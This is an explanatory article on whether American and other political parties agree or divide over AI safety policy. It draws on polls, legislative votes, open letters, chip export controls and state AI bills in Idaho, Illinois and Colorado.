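# Party politics and AI safety policy, at home and in international negotiations

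## What counts as party division and what counts as AI safety policy

AI safety policy consists of the rules and public bodies through which governments try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Examples include a duty to test a new model before release, a duty to report serious incidents to the state, and a government institute that examines models. The rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first government safety institutes, in Britain and the United States, date from 2023, and few parties had a settled position on AI safety when legislators began to write bills about it.

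Parties in most democracies have so far fought less over AI safety than over taxes, climate and immigration. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) wrote that early AI policymaking in the United States "appeared bipartisan", though their title suggests they did not expect that to last. Whether the parties really agree depends a good deal on which policies one counts as AI safety policy and what one accepts as evidence of disagreement.

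### Safety policy and the rest of AI policy

Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 210 bills, introduced in 42 American states in 2025, that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Such counts cover very different kinds of law. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* lists California's narrow laws of 2024 on election deepfakes (fabricated recordings of candidates), warning labels on AI-generated content, digital replicas of performers, and disclosure of the data that developers train on. None of those is safety policy in the sense above. Colorado's law on "high-risk" AI is harder to classify because it requires developers to monitor their systems, much as a safety law would. But it addresses discrimination against individuals, so it belongs with consumer protection.

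Copyright, jobs and the siting of data centres also fall outside AI safety policy. Grossmann, who hosts a podcast for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said in the episode *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in* that AI policy is turning into energy, health, education, foreign and economic development policy all at once. Each of those fields has its own party disputes.

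Party division over AI is clearest on work. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches, given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, for passages on AI and employment, and used a language model to sort what each speaker proposed. Calls to promote and invest in AI made up 55.2% of the proposals, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2.3%. The parties divided along ordinary left-right lines. Conservatives, liberals and the radical right wanted adoption with few limits, the radical left wanted restriction, greens split evenly, and social democrats worried about the threat but still leaned towards adoption. "Regulation" in this study means things like limits on workplace surveillance and taxes on robots, so it tells us little about how the same parties would vote on testing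 a frontier model.

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found that Democratic and liberal state lawmakers were more likely than others to support bills that set consumer-protection requirements for AI. By contrast, majorities of both parties back a national moratorium on building data centres (66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans), according to the consultancy Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026).

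Someone who says the parties agree about AI and someone who says they are bitterly divided may both be right, but about different bills. Some bills also combine subjects. A federal preemption law, which overrides state laws on the same subject, could remove both a state's deepfake rules and its testing requirements, and a legislator who votes against it may care about only one of them.

### The vocabulary of party conflict

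The American political scientist Donald Stokes drew the most useful distinction, between valence issues and position issues. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, objected to picturing all politics as a line from left to right on which parties choose a spot. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same outcome, and parties compete over who can deliver it. On a position issue, parties and voters want different outcomes. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, use the economy to illustrate both. Every voter prefers a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to get there by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them is a position issue. Stokes counted prohibition, the American fight over banning alcohol, as a position issue.

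As the economy example shows, one subject can contain both kinds. Knowing that parties agree on a goal tells us very little about whether they agree on the means.

Issue ownership is the public's habit of trusting one party more on a given subject. Magyar and colleagues note that a party gains from it when voters think the party is competent on the subject, but not necessarily when they only associate the party with it. In the United States, Republicans own crime and Democrats own healthcare. In a July Pew Research Center survey, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), 43% of adults agreed more with Republicans on crime and 29% with Democrats, while Democrats led by 14 points on healthcare. On AI, 51% agreed with neither party.

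A party cue is a signal from party leaders that tells supporters which side to take. Cues are hard to observe directly, but their likely effects appear in Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026), a table of poll answers going back to 2016. In May 2024, with Joe Biden as president, 71% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats called the federal budget deficit a very big problem. By April 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the figures were 62% and 66%. Over the same period, the figures for inflation went from 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats to 55% and 74%. Pew did not record what its respondents had heard from politicians, so some of them may have been reacting to who held the White House. Either way, their answers depended largely on party and rather little on the deficit.

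Issue polarisation means that parties or their voters move to opposed positions on a policy question, as distinct from a division that has stayed wide. Between November 2016 and April 2021, the share of Republicans who called gun violence a very big problem fell from 29% to 18%, while the share of Democrats rose from 64% to 73%. That is polarisation, or a fair proxy for it, since Pew asked about the size of the problem and not about gun laws. On climate change, Republicans went from 17% to 14% over the past decade and Democrats from 61% to 63%, so the two sides started far apart and have hardly moved.

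Researchers also distinguish issue polarisation from affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the other party, and from how far apart people believe the parties are. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment on the last two. When participants encountered agreement from the other party, both Democrats and Republicans lowered their estimates of how far apart the parties were on policy. Disagreement within their own party had a similar effect on Democrats but a much smaller one on Republicans. If that carries over to real politics, well-publicised agreement between a Democrat and a Republican could make the parties seem less divided on a subject without changing what either party wants.

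### Polls, votes and sponsors

The simplest measure of division is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a poll question. Suppose 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats say companies should have to pass a safety review before they release a new AI model. The gap is 12 points, but a clear majority of each party is in favour.

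If the gap between two parties is 50 points or more, at least one of them lacks a majority for the proposal. If both had majorities, support in the less keen party would be above 50%, so support in the keener party would have to be above 100%.

The rule does not run backwards, though. A 12-point gap could also come from 44% and 56%, with only one party's majority in favour, or from 20% and 32%, with hardly anyone in favour. Penta Group cites a real 12-point gap on safety review before release, from the AI Policy Institute, and gives no party shares with it. From that number alone nobody could tell which of these pictures is the true one. (National majorities can mislead in the opposite direction: 87% of one party and 31% of the other comes to about 59% overall, which sounds like consensus and is nothing of the kind.)

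The gap between the parties has a larger sampling error than either party's figure, because it combines the errors in both. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) used a large sample of 5,103 adults, with a margin of error of 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats, or about 3 points on the gap. In an ordinary poll of a thousand people, the margin on the gap is more like 6 or 7 points, so a 12-point gap is hard to tell from an 8-point one.

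Poll respondents may also face no consequences for the opinions they give. Recorded votes are better in this respect because legislators have to answer for them. Party division can be measured by comparing the share of each party that votes yes. The extreme case is a party-line vote, in which nearly all members of one party oppose nearly all members of another. Voting records leave out everything that never reached a vote. Party leaders decide what gets to the floor, and sponsors often remove whatever the other side would refuse before they ask for a vote, so a lopsided result may only mean that nothing controversial was left in the bill. Penta Group notes that a House committee passed an AI security bill 29–0 in June 2026, but that vote is good evidence only of those 29 members' support for that bill.

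In many parliaments outside the United States, members vote as their party instructs, with governing parties backing the government's bills and opposition parties attacking them. A split vote there may therefore reflect who holds office more than what the parties think of AI. Chueri and Törnberg found a similar pattern in speeches, where governing parties were more inclined to present AI as an opportunity and opposition parties as a threat, even after adjusting for ideology, country and year.

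Cross-party sponsorship, where legislators from different parties put their names to the same bill, shows legislators' intentions on bills that never come to a vote. But a signature commits nobody to fight for the bill, and the signers may come from a faction, a group within a party that differs from its leadership on the subject. Four senators, two from each party, are sponsoring the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Penta Group describes as a way to stay ahead of China. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley signed a joint letter demanding that data centres disclose their energy use. Penta Group thinks such pairings could easily break up once discussion moves from disclosure to enforcement, and that seems right for people who agree on a first step but have not discussed the next one.

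### How wide is a wide gap

Calling AI safety policy "less polarised" requires comparing it with something else. Gracia and Shepard's survey, which Pew ran from 20 to 26 April 2026, allows that comparison because it asked supporters of each party the same question about 13 national problems at the same time. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who called each issue a very big problem, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

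| Problem | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 14% | 63% | 49 |
| Illegal immigration | 60% | 17% | 43 |
| Gun violence | 27% | 68% | 41 |
| Affordability of healthcare | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| Role of money in politics | 70% | 79% | 9 |

On climate, immigration and guns, the gap between the parties exceeds 40 points, and a majority of one party holds a view that only a small minority of the other shares. The gap on healthcare costs looks substantial by itself, but most people in both parties agree. A claim that a subject is less polarised than the top three should rest on a gap well under 40 points on a comparable question, and preferably on majorities of both parties taking the same side.

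Party gaps are hard to compare because they vary with the question asked and can shrink for reasons that have little to do with agreement. When Pew asked in March 2026 whether the federal government should do more about climate change, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said it should, a gap of 56 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Pew has never found that gap below 51 points in ten years of asking. So a question about action divided people somewhat more than a question about worry. On immigration, Gallup (2025) found that the share of Republicans who wanted less of it had dropped by 40 points in a year, to 48%. Mahoning Matters (2025), an Ohio news site, reported that the Democratic share in the same poll had fallen from 28% to 16%, so the gap narrowed from 60 points to 32. Illegal immigration had fallen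 sharply under a Republican president, so many Republicans presumably had what they wanted, while Democrats had not moved towards the Republican view.

AI is not among Pew's 13 problems, which suggests why it is hard to compare with guns. Hardly anyone votes on AI. In *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a voter poll from the news outlet Puck, 4% put it among their top two issues. Low priority can't fully explain the small party gaps, since climate change also got 4% and gun rights 2%. But Americans have heard their parties argue about climate and guns for decades and know which side they are supposed to be on, while on AI they mostly don't. In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026), 17% said Democrats handle AI better, 17% said Republicans do, and the remaining two-thirds picked neither party over the other.

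Respondents with no opinion make the gap between parties look smaller. Suppose 40% of each party has no opinion on a proposal, and the rest split 80 to 20 in favour in one party and 20 to 80 in the other. The gap among people with opinions is 60 points. The published table shows 48% support in one party and 12% in the other, a gap of 36 points, so the subject looks less divisive than guns. If the undecided later pick up cues and split as the others did, the published gap rises to 60 points even though nobody has changed sides.

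Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) gives some sign of how quickly this could happen. Democrats and Republicans stood 24 points apart on whether government has done too little to regulate AI, but 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The questions differ, so the jump isn't a clean measure of how naming the two politicians affects answers. The 65-point gap was also the smallest among the eight subjects on which Annenberg compared Harris and Trump, with immigration, inflation and the economy at 75 or 76. Annenberg's researchers suggest that AI's novelty may be the reason. A subject can be less polarised because people agree about it or because nobody has yet encouraged them to disagree, and a single poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

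Three questions remain. Why have parties that disagree about so much agreed on AI safety policy, to the extent that they have? Does the agreement hold in other countries, with different parties and different rules for forming governments? And does it hold in international negotiations, where a government has to satisfy both foreign partners and its own public, a situation the political scientist Robert Putnam called a two-level game?

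## The view that parties agree because the danger is shared

One explanation for the agreement is that advanced AI threatens everyone alike. If an AI system helped somebody release a pathogen or disable a power grid, the victims would include supporters of every party. A tax change, by contrast, leaves some voters richer and others poorer, so each party can champion one of the groups. Nobody would campaign for a catastrophe, which makes preventing one a valence issue in Stokes's sense. People who hold this view expect the agreement to last, because they think it comes from reasons that any voter can weigh and that party leaders can't easily talk people out of.

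Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, came close to this view in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. They wrote that "Democrats and Republicans are of one mind on AI regulation", because 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict rules in April 2025. They had expected a divide, since the parties usually differ over regulating business, and they called voters on both sides "justifiably nervous". They reported that party made no significant difference once they adjusted for ideology, race, age and other traits, though adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties.

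Campaigners put the view more strongly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that lobbies for limits on advanced AI, told its subscribers in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* that preventing harm from AI "seems to be one of the few issues aligning the Left and Right". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Public First with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, said "This issue is one that transcends party labels", according to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*.

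### Why a shared danger might produce agreement

The argument starts from the claim that an AI accident would harm people regardless of how they vote. Many people in both parties seem to accept the danger. In the Amherst poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. But a shared danger isn't enough to make parties agree. Floods and heatwaves hit Republicans and Democrats alike, yet climate change still divides them deeply. Covid-19 killed supporters of both parties, and Americans still fought over masks and vaccines largely along party lines. Anyone who expects the parties to agree on AI has to explain how it differs from climate change and Covid-19.

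Neither party owns AI as a political issue. In an Annenberg survey comparing Harris with Trump, 24% of respondents thought the two would have done roughly the same job on AI, while 7% thought so about immigration, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could gain by persuading voters it had the right approach.

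That helps the shared-danger view as long as the parties compete to look competent. But a party could also gain by picking a fight, and the incentive to do so has grown. In May 2026 few voters ranked AI among their top issues. In that November's midterm elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The two questions are very different, and data centres probably account for much of the rise, but a party clearly has more to gain from the subject now than it did in the spring.

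AI also differs from climate change in who raised the alarm. The best-known warnings about AI came from scientists and AI companies, so they weren't obviously tied to a party. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, also signed, but that doesn't make the statement a Democratic one.

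This part of the argument looks weaker than it did. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He was disputing the danger itself, not a particular remedy, and no one influences Republicans more. If Republican voters have good reasons of their own to worry, most of them should still be worried a year later. If they adopt his view instead, the parties agreed earlier mostly because no one had told Republican voters to disagree.

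Finally, people on the left and the right distrust large technology companies. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026. Sanders objected that executives make decisions about AI for profit. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

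Distrust of AI companies is a weaker basis for safety rules than it seems, because people distrust the companies for different reasons. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot and a scientist who fears losing control of a model may both want to restrain OpenAI, but a child-protection law would satisfy only the parent. Some on the right also distrust the government. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused "Silicon Valley and the federal government" of trying to supplant the human person. Someone who believes that may not want a federal agency deciding which models are safe.

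### The open letters

People who hold this view most often cite the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists as signatories Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) separately confirmed on the day of release that Bannon and Hinton had signed.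 The institute counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, among the signatories.

Bannon, Beck and Rice also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that the institute and its allies published that March. The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Public Citizen on the left, and the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders on the right.

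There are probably few other subjects on which Bannon and Rice would sign the same text. But most of the political figures who signed these letters are broadcasters and former officials, who don't have to vote on a bill or explain themselves to a party leader. The letters show that people from opposite camps can share a fear, but not that their parties will act on it together.

Jacobson and colleagues offer a rival account of the agreement in the United States, arguing that AI kept its appeal in both parties because advocates worked to preserve it. Advocates recruited credible voices, especially academics, proposed flexible policies, and avoided tying AI to subjects that already divided the parties. On this account, the danger may well be shared, but agreement depends on how skilfully people present it.

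Some campaigners act as if a shared danger is not enough to keep the parties in agreement. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* is a forum post about the risk that opposition to AI safety "becomes part of one party's ideology". Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, among them Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The group would have less reason to spend that money if it thought the danger alone would hold the parties together.

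### Chip exports to China

American controls on chip exports can be used to test whether parties that fear the same danger will agree on a law. Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable AI models, and the American firm Nvidia is the leading supplier. The US Commerce Department decides which of these chips may go to China, and members of both parties have feared for years that the Chinese military will benefit from them. The controls aren't AI safety policy, because they are aimed at a rival country and not at accidents.

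In 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill, as Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In December 2025 the administration then agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

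Lawmakers tried again in January 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The committee's version would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain export licences and a chance to block them. By July, lawmakers were trying to add this and two related bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The defence bill that the House passed contained nothing comparable.

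The push gathered speed in November. Lau and colleagues write that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported putting chip limits in the final bill.

In early December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include all three measures, though Congress had still to pass the package. Eastland describes their content:

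- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. A version that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch firm ASML.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring stocks.

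Here members of both parties did move from seeing a danger to backing a remedy. Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most left-wing Democrats, backs all three measures, and AI OVERWATCH is Banks's latest effort. They persisted against a powerful American company and a president who had approved H200 sales. But China was as much of a danger in 2025, when the same kind of measure failed, and Nvidia's standing in Washington had changed much more since then.

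The chip case also involves a foreign adversary that both parties opposed before AI became a concern. An accident at an American company would not. Fear of China even works against agreement on safety rules at home. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that in September Jeffries wanted "decisive congressional action immediately" on AI, while Johnson said companies could slow themselves down and rejected a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". Two months later both men supported the chip limits. Fear of China gave Johnson a reason both to restrict exports and to leave American developers alone.

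### Agreeing on a danger without agreeing on a remedy

The main objection to this view is that people can fear the same thing and want opposite policies. Even on chips, some who share the fear oppose the law. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman agrees that Congress should worry about military use and smuggling. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American firms might have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He expects chip limits to help Huawei in the same way, so he wants Congress to leave them out of the defence bill. He could be wrong, but he and Banks disagree about what will work against China, and more alarm about China won't resolve that disagreement.

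The same problem arose at the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology and send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories. Doing both would be very difficult. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, told NPR that "the real fight is what governance looks like."

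People who signed the same statement don't always mean the same thing by it. The Statement on Superintelligence includes the word "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He regards it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Sanders, by contrast, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

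People who hold the shared-danger view reply that the parties are converging on remedies too. The 33 principles include an off-switch for powerful systems, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems whose control is in doubt, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Congress Must Pass a New Federal Law on AI Governance* sees an "emerging consensus" on audits and licensing, and credits a draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, to help write legislation.

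This reply has some force, since a list that includes criminal penalties is much more than a slogan. But the agreement seems to weaken as the wording gets closer to law. Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that some of its liability provisions "will need elaboration", and liability is the part that would affect companies most. In November, Trahan was reportedly reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill that she and Obernolte had introduced, and she may go ahead without him. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* concludes that views in Congress "now largely track party lines", with Democrats mostly wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly wanting a hands-off approach.

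A defender of this view could make the weaker claim that a shared danger keeps parties from opposing safety itself, so they argue only about how to achieve it, much as they do with the economy. This claim is easier to defend, and Trump's "HOAX" post is the main evidence against it. But parties have always argued about how to run the economy, so the weaker claim gives no reason to expect them to keep agreeing on AI safety policy.

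## The view that agreement ends once rules carry costs

Another explanation of the agreement implies that it will end. On this view, when a subject is new, the parties haven't worked out which side they are on, and nobody has proposed a rule that would burden anyone much. Legislators of every party can vote for a study group or a duty to disclose. When someone introduces a bill that would make companies spend money or give an agency new powers, the parties return to their existing views on companies and agencies, and the vote splits.

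People who attribute the parties' agreement to a shared danger can accept that AI is a new political issue. The dispute is over whether voters' fear will still keep the parties in agreement when costly legislation comes up.

Jacobson and colleagues have developed this view most fully for AI. They credited skilful advocates with the early agreement in American states, but argued that the advocates were exploiting conditions that wouldn't last.

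### Four triggers

They name four things that can set off party conflict over a new subject:

- **How advocates define the problem.** An algorithm that nobody can inspect is a new problem, and parties have no position on it. An algorithm that charges Black customers more belongs to an argument about race that the parties have had for decades.
- **Which policy tool they choose.** A duty to notify people asks little of anyone. Formal regulation by an agency brings in the old dispute over the size of government.
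- **Who testifies.** Legislators know which side business associations and civil rights groups usually take, and they react accordingly. Professors are harder to place.
- **Which policy field the bill lands in.** Political scientists call such a field a policy subsystem. It consists of the officials, legislators and lobbyists who regularly deal with a subject like insurance or policing, and it comes with the arguments they are used to having.

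AI falls under many policy fields at once, so advocates can choose among them. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles the better-known practice of venue shopping, in which advocates look for a friendly court, committee or agency, but here they look for a favorable way to classify the subject. A bill on facial recognition can be a policing bill, a privacy bill or a schools bill, and legislators who would fight over a policing bill may agree on a schools bill.

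The triggers tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one ended agreement in any one case. Once a bill is about insurance, for example, insurers will testify, and the argument will probably be about unfair prices.

### What state legislators thought in 2022

In December 2021 the researchers surveyed all 7,355 American state legislators by email about AI. By early 2022 they had answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

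About 96% of respondents said AI needed careful management, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties on either of these general questions. The table shows the questions for which the study gives figures for each party.

| Legislators who said that ... | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
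| they would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| government needs to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| risks outweigh benefits in content recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |
| risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

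Among Republicans who didn't want formal regulation, most (53%) wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives, and only 8% would have left companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support legislation to build government's own capacity and expertise in AI. That gap matters for AI safety policy because government has to be able to examine a model to enforce rules about it.

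The researchers also asked legislators to rank seven kinds of adviser. The widest difference was over private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave significantly more weight to intergovernmental bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union. They also leaned towards academics in general, but the two parties ranked academics equally on specific questions about ethics or about security and competitiveness.

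So legislators who thought it was time to regulate had different ideas of what that meant. The 65% figure probably includes many Republicans who had fairly mild regulation in mind.

The small sample makes the agreement less certain than the disagreement. About 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans replied, so a gap between the parties has to reach roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The survey could easily have missed a real gap of 10 points on regulating now. The gaps on formal regulation and government capacity are too wide to be explained by chance, though legislators who answer an email about AI may differ from the 98% who did not reply.

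### Idaho and Illinois

Jacobson and colleagues then looked at what legislators did. State legislatures passed 19 measures on AI between 2019 and 2022. Most only set up commissions, built capacity or encouraged the technology, but six created new rules. The study covers five of those six, grouped into four cases.

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate pretrial risk assessment, software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The sponsor, a Republican named Greg Chaney, at first wanted proof that the software was free of bias. At the committee hearing another member denied that the bias existed, and a spokesman for defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". He said the real unfairness was cash bail. Chaney and his allies then complained instead that nobody could see how the software worked.

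The bill narrowly passed committee. Chaney then proposed an amendment that deleted the original text and required the tools to be "transparent" and the data behind them to be open to the public (Idaho Legislature, *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118*, 2019). The House passed the amended bill 66–2, the Senate 33–0, and the House again 60–0 (LegiScan, *ID H0118*, 2019).

Groups that rarely agree had backed the bill even before the amendment. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported it because pretrial risk assessment tools "maintain racial bias", and asked for more. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), written for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that scores bills, gave it a +1 under a heading about public access to government information.

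The bail industry also backed the bill. Bail companies earn nothing from defendants whom a court releases based on a software score, and the head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft it. The rule did carry costs, but they fell on software vendors, who lost their trade secrets.

In Illinois, the same subject came back in a tougher form. In 2019 the state's legislature passed a law requiring employers that use AI to analyse video job interviews to notify applicants, explain how the system worked and get their consent. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019), the Senate dropped the requirement that notice and consent be in writing. The Senate vote was 58–0 and the final House vote 115–0. Two of the three witnesses who registered support in a House committee represented the Chamber of Commerce.

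Two years later a new bill required employers who relied only on AI to choose interviewees to report the race and ethnicity of applicants to the state. It included no fee, certification or penalty. A Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". The Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus presented it as a bill about race in *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes advances*. The House passed it 112–5 and the Senate 43–11 (Illinois General Assembly, 2021). Jacobson and colleagues describe an emerging partisan vote, with a small bloc of Republicans against. A stronger description would be hard to support, since nearly all of the House voted yes.

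They suspect that the 2019 agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted a weak law as a step towards a stronger one, while Republicans may have liked it because it cost business little and implied that AI in hiring was acceptable. If so, the parties voted together because they expected different things to follow. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned at the time that notification might give employers cover while doing nothing about discrimination.

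### Two Colorado bills

The most instructive comparison is between two AI bills that Colorado's legislature handled a year apart. Democrats controlled both chambers throughout, and Senator Janet Buckner was a sponsor of both bills.

Colorado's insurance law, summarised in the General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), forbids insurers to use outside data, algorithms or predictive models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or similar traits. Insurers must tell the state which data they use, test for discrimination and have a senior officer vouch for the result.

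Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, SB169, set off every trigger. Three of its sponsors wrote an opinion article asking insurers to make sure they weren't "discriminating against people of color" (Buckner, Esgar and Ricks, 2021). In InsuranceNewsNet's *Consumer and civil rights groups urge Colorado legislators to take action*, supporters spoke of "systemic biases" in the insurance market. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. No academics testified. All 25 sponsors were Democrats (LegiScan, *CO SB169*, 2021). The bill passed 21–14 in the Senate and 41–23 in the House, which Jacobson and colleagues classify as a party-line vote.

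The 2022 bill put firm limits on facial recognition. Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) describes a law that requires public agencies to give notice before they use the technology, publish an accountability report and have a person review serious decisions. Police need a warrant or a comparable justification to track people with it. Schools couldn't sign new contracts for it until July 2025.

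The final votes were 28–7 in the Senate and 53–12 in the House. According to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022), all 21 Senate Democrats voted yes and the 14 Republicans split evenly. Some Republicans who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill supported this one.

Jacobson and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the witnesses and to the bill's combination of schools with policing, which kept it from becoming an ordinary fight about crime. Six academics testified, all in favour. The opposition was weak. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB22-113* (2022) records an April hearing at which the opponents were the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a young company that sells facial recognition to police and had little experience of lobbying.

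At least some of the Republican votes have a simpler explanation. Most law enforcement organisations dropped their opposition after the sponsors agreed that police could use the technology once they had probable cause, according to Colorado Politics' *State Senate approves restricting facial recognition technology in Colorado* (2022). Republicans who follow the police's position on such matters no longer had a reason to vote no. The Republican leader in the Senate, Chris Holbert, opposed the bill partly because it did not permanently ban facial recognition in public schools.

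The cost of a rule does not explain these five votes very well. The Illinois reporting duty was cheap but lost some Republicans, while the facial recognition law was demanding and still won half the Republicans in the Senate. Who had to comply seems to have mattered more. Republicans opposed the insurance bill, which put duties on an established private industry, but were much more willing to restrain public agencies or software vendors without political allies. However, the bills that lost Republican votes were also the ones whose sponsors talked most about race, so we can't tell from five votes whether Republicans were reacting to that or to who was regulated.

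### What the evidence can't reach

The most obvious weakness of this evidence is its age, since the last of these votes took place in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The questionnaire introduced AI to legislators through examples such as spam filters and software that diagnoses skin cancer, so few of them were probably thinking of frontier developers.

The study also covers only bills that became law, as the researchers acknowledge. It leaves out bills that party conflict killed in committee, so it probably understates how often parties block AI rules.

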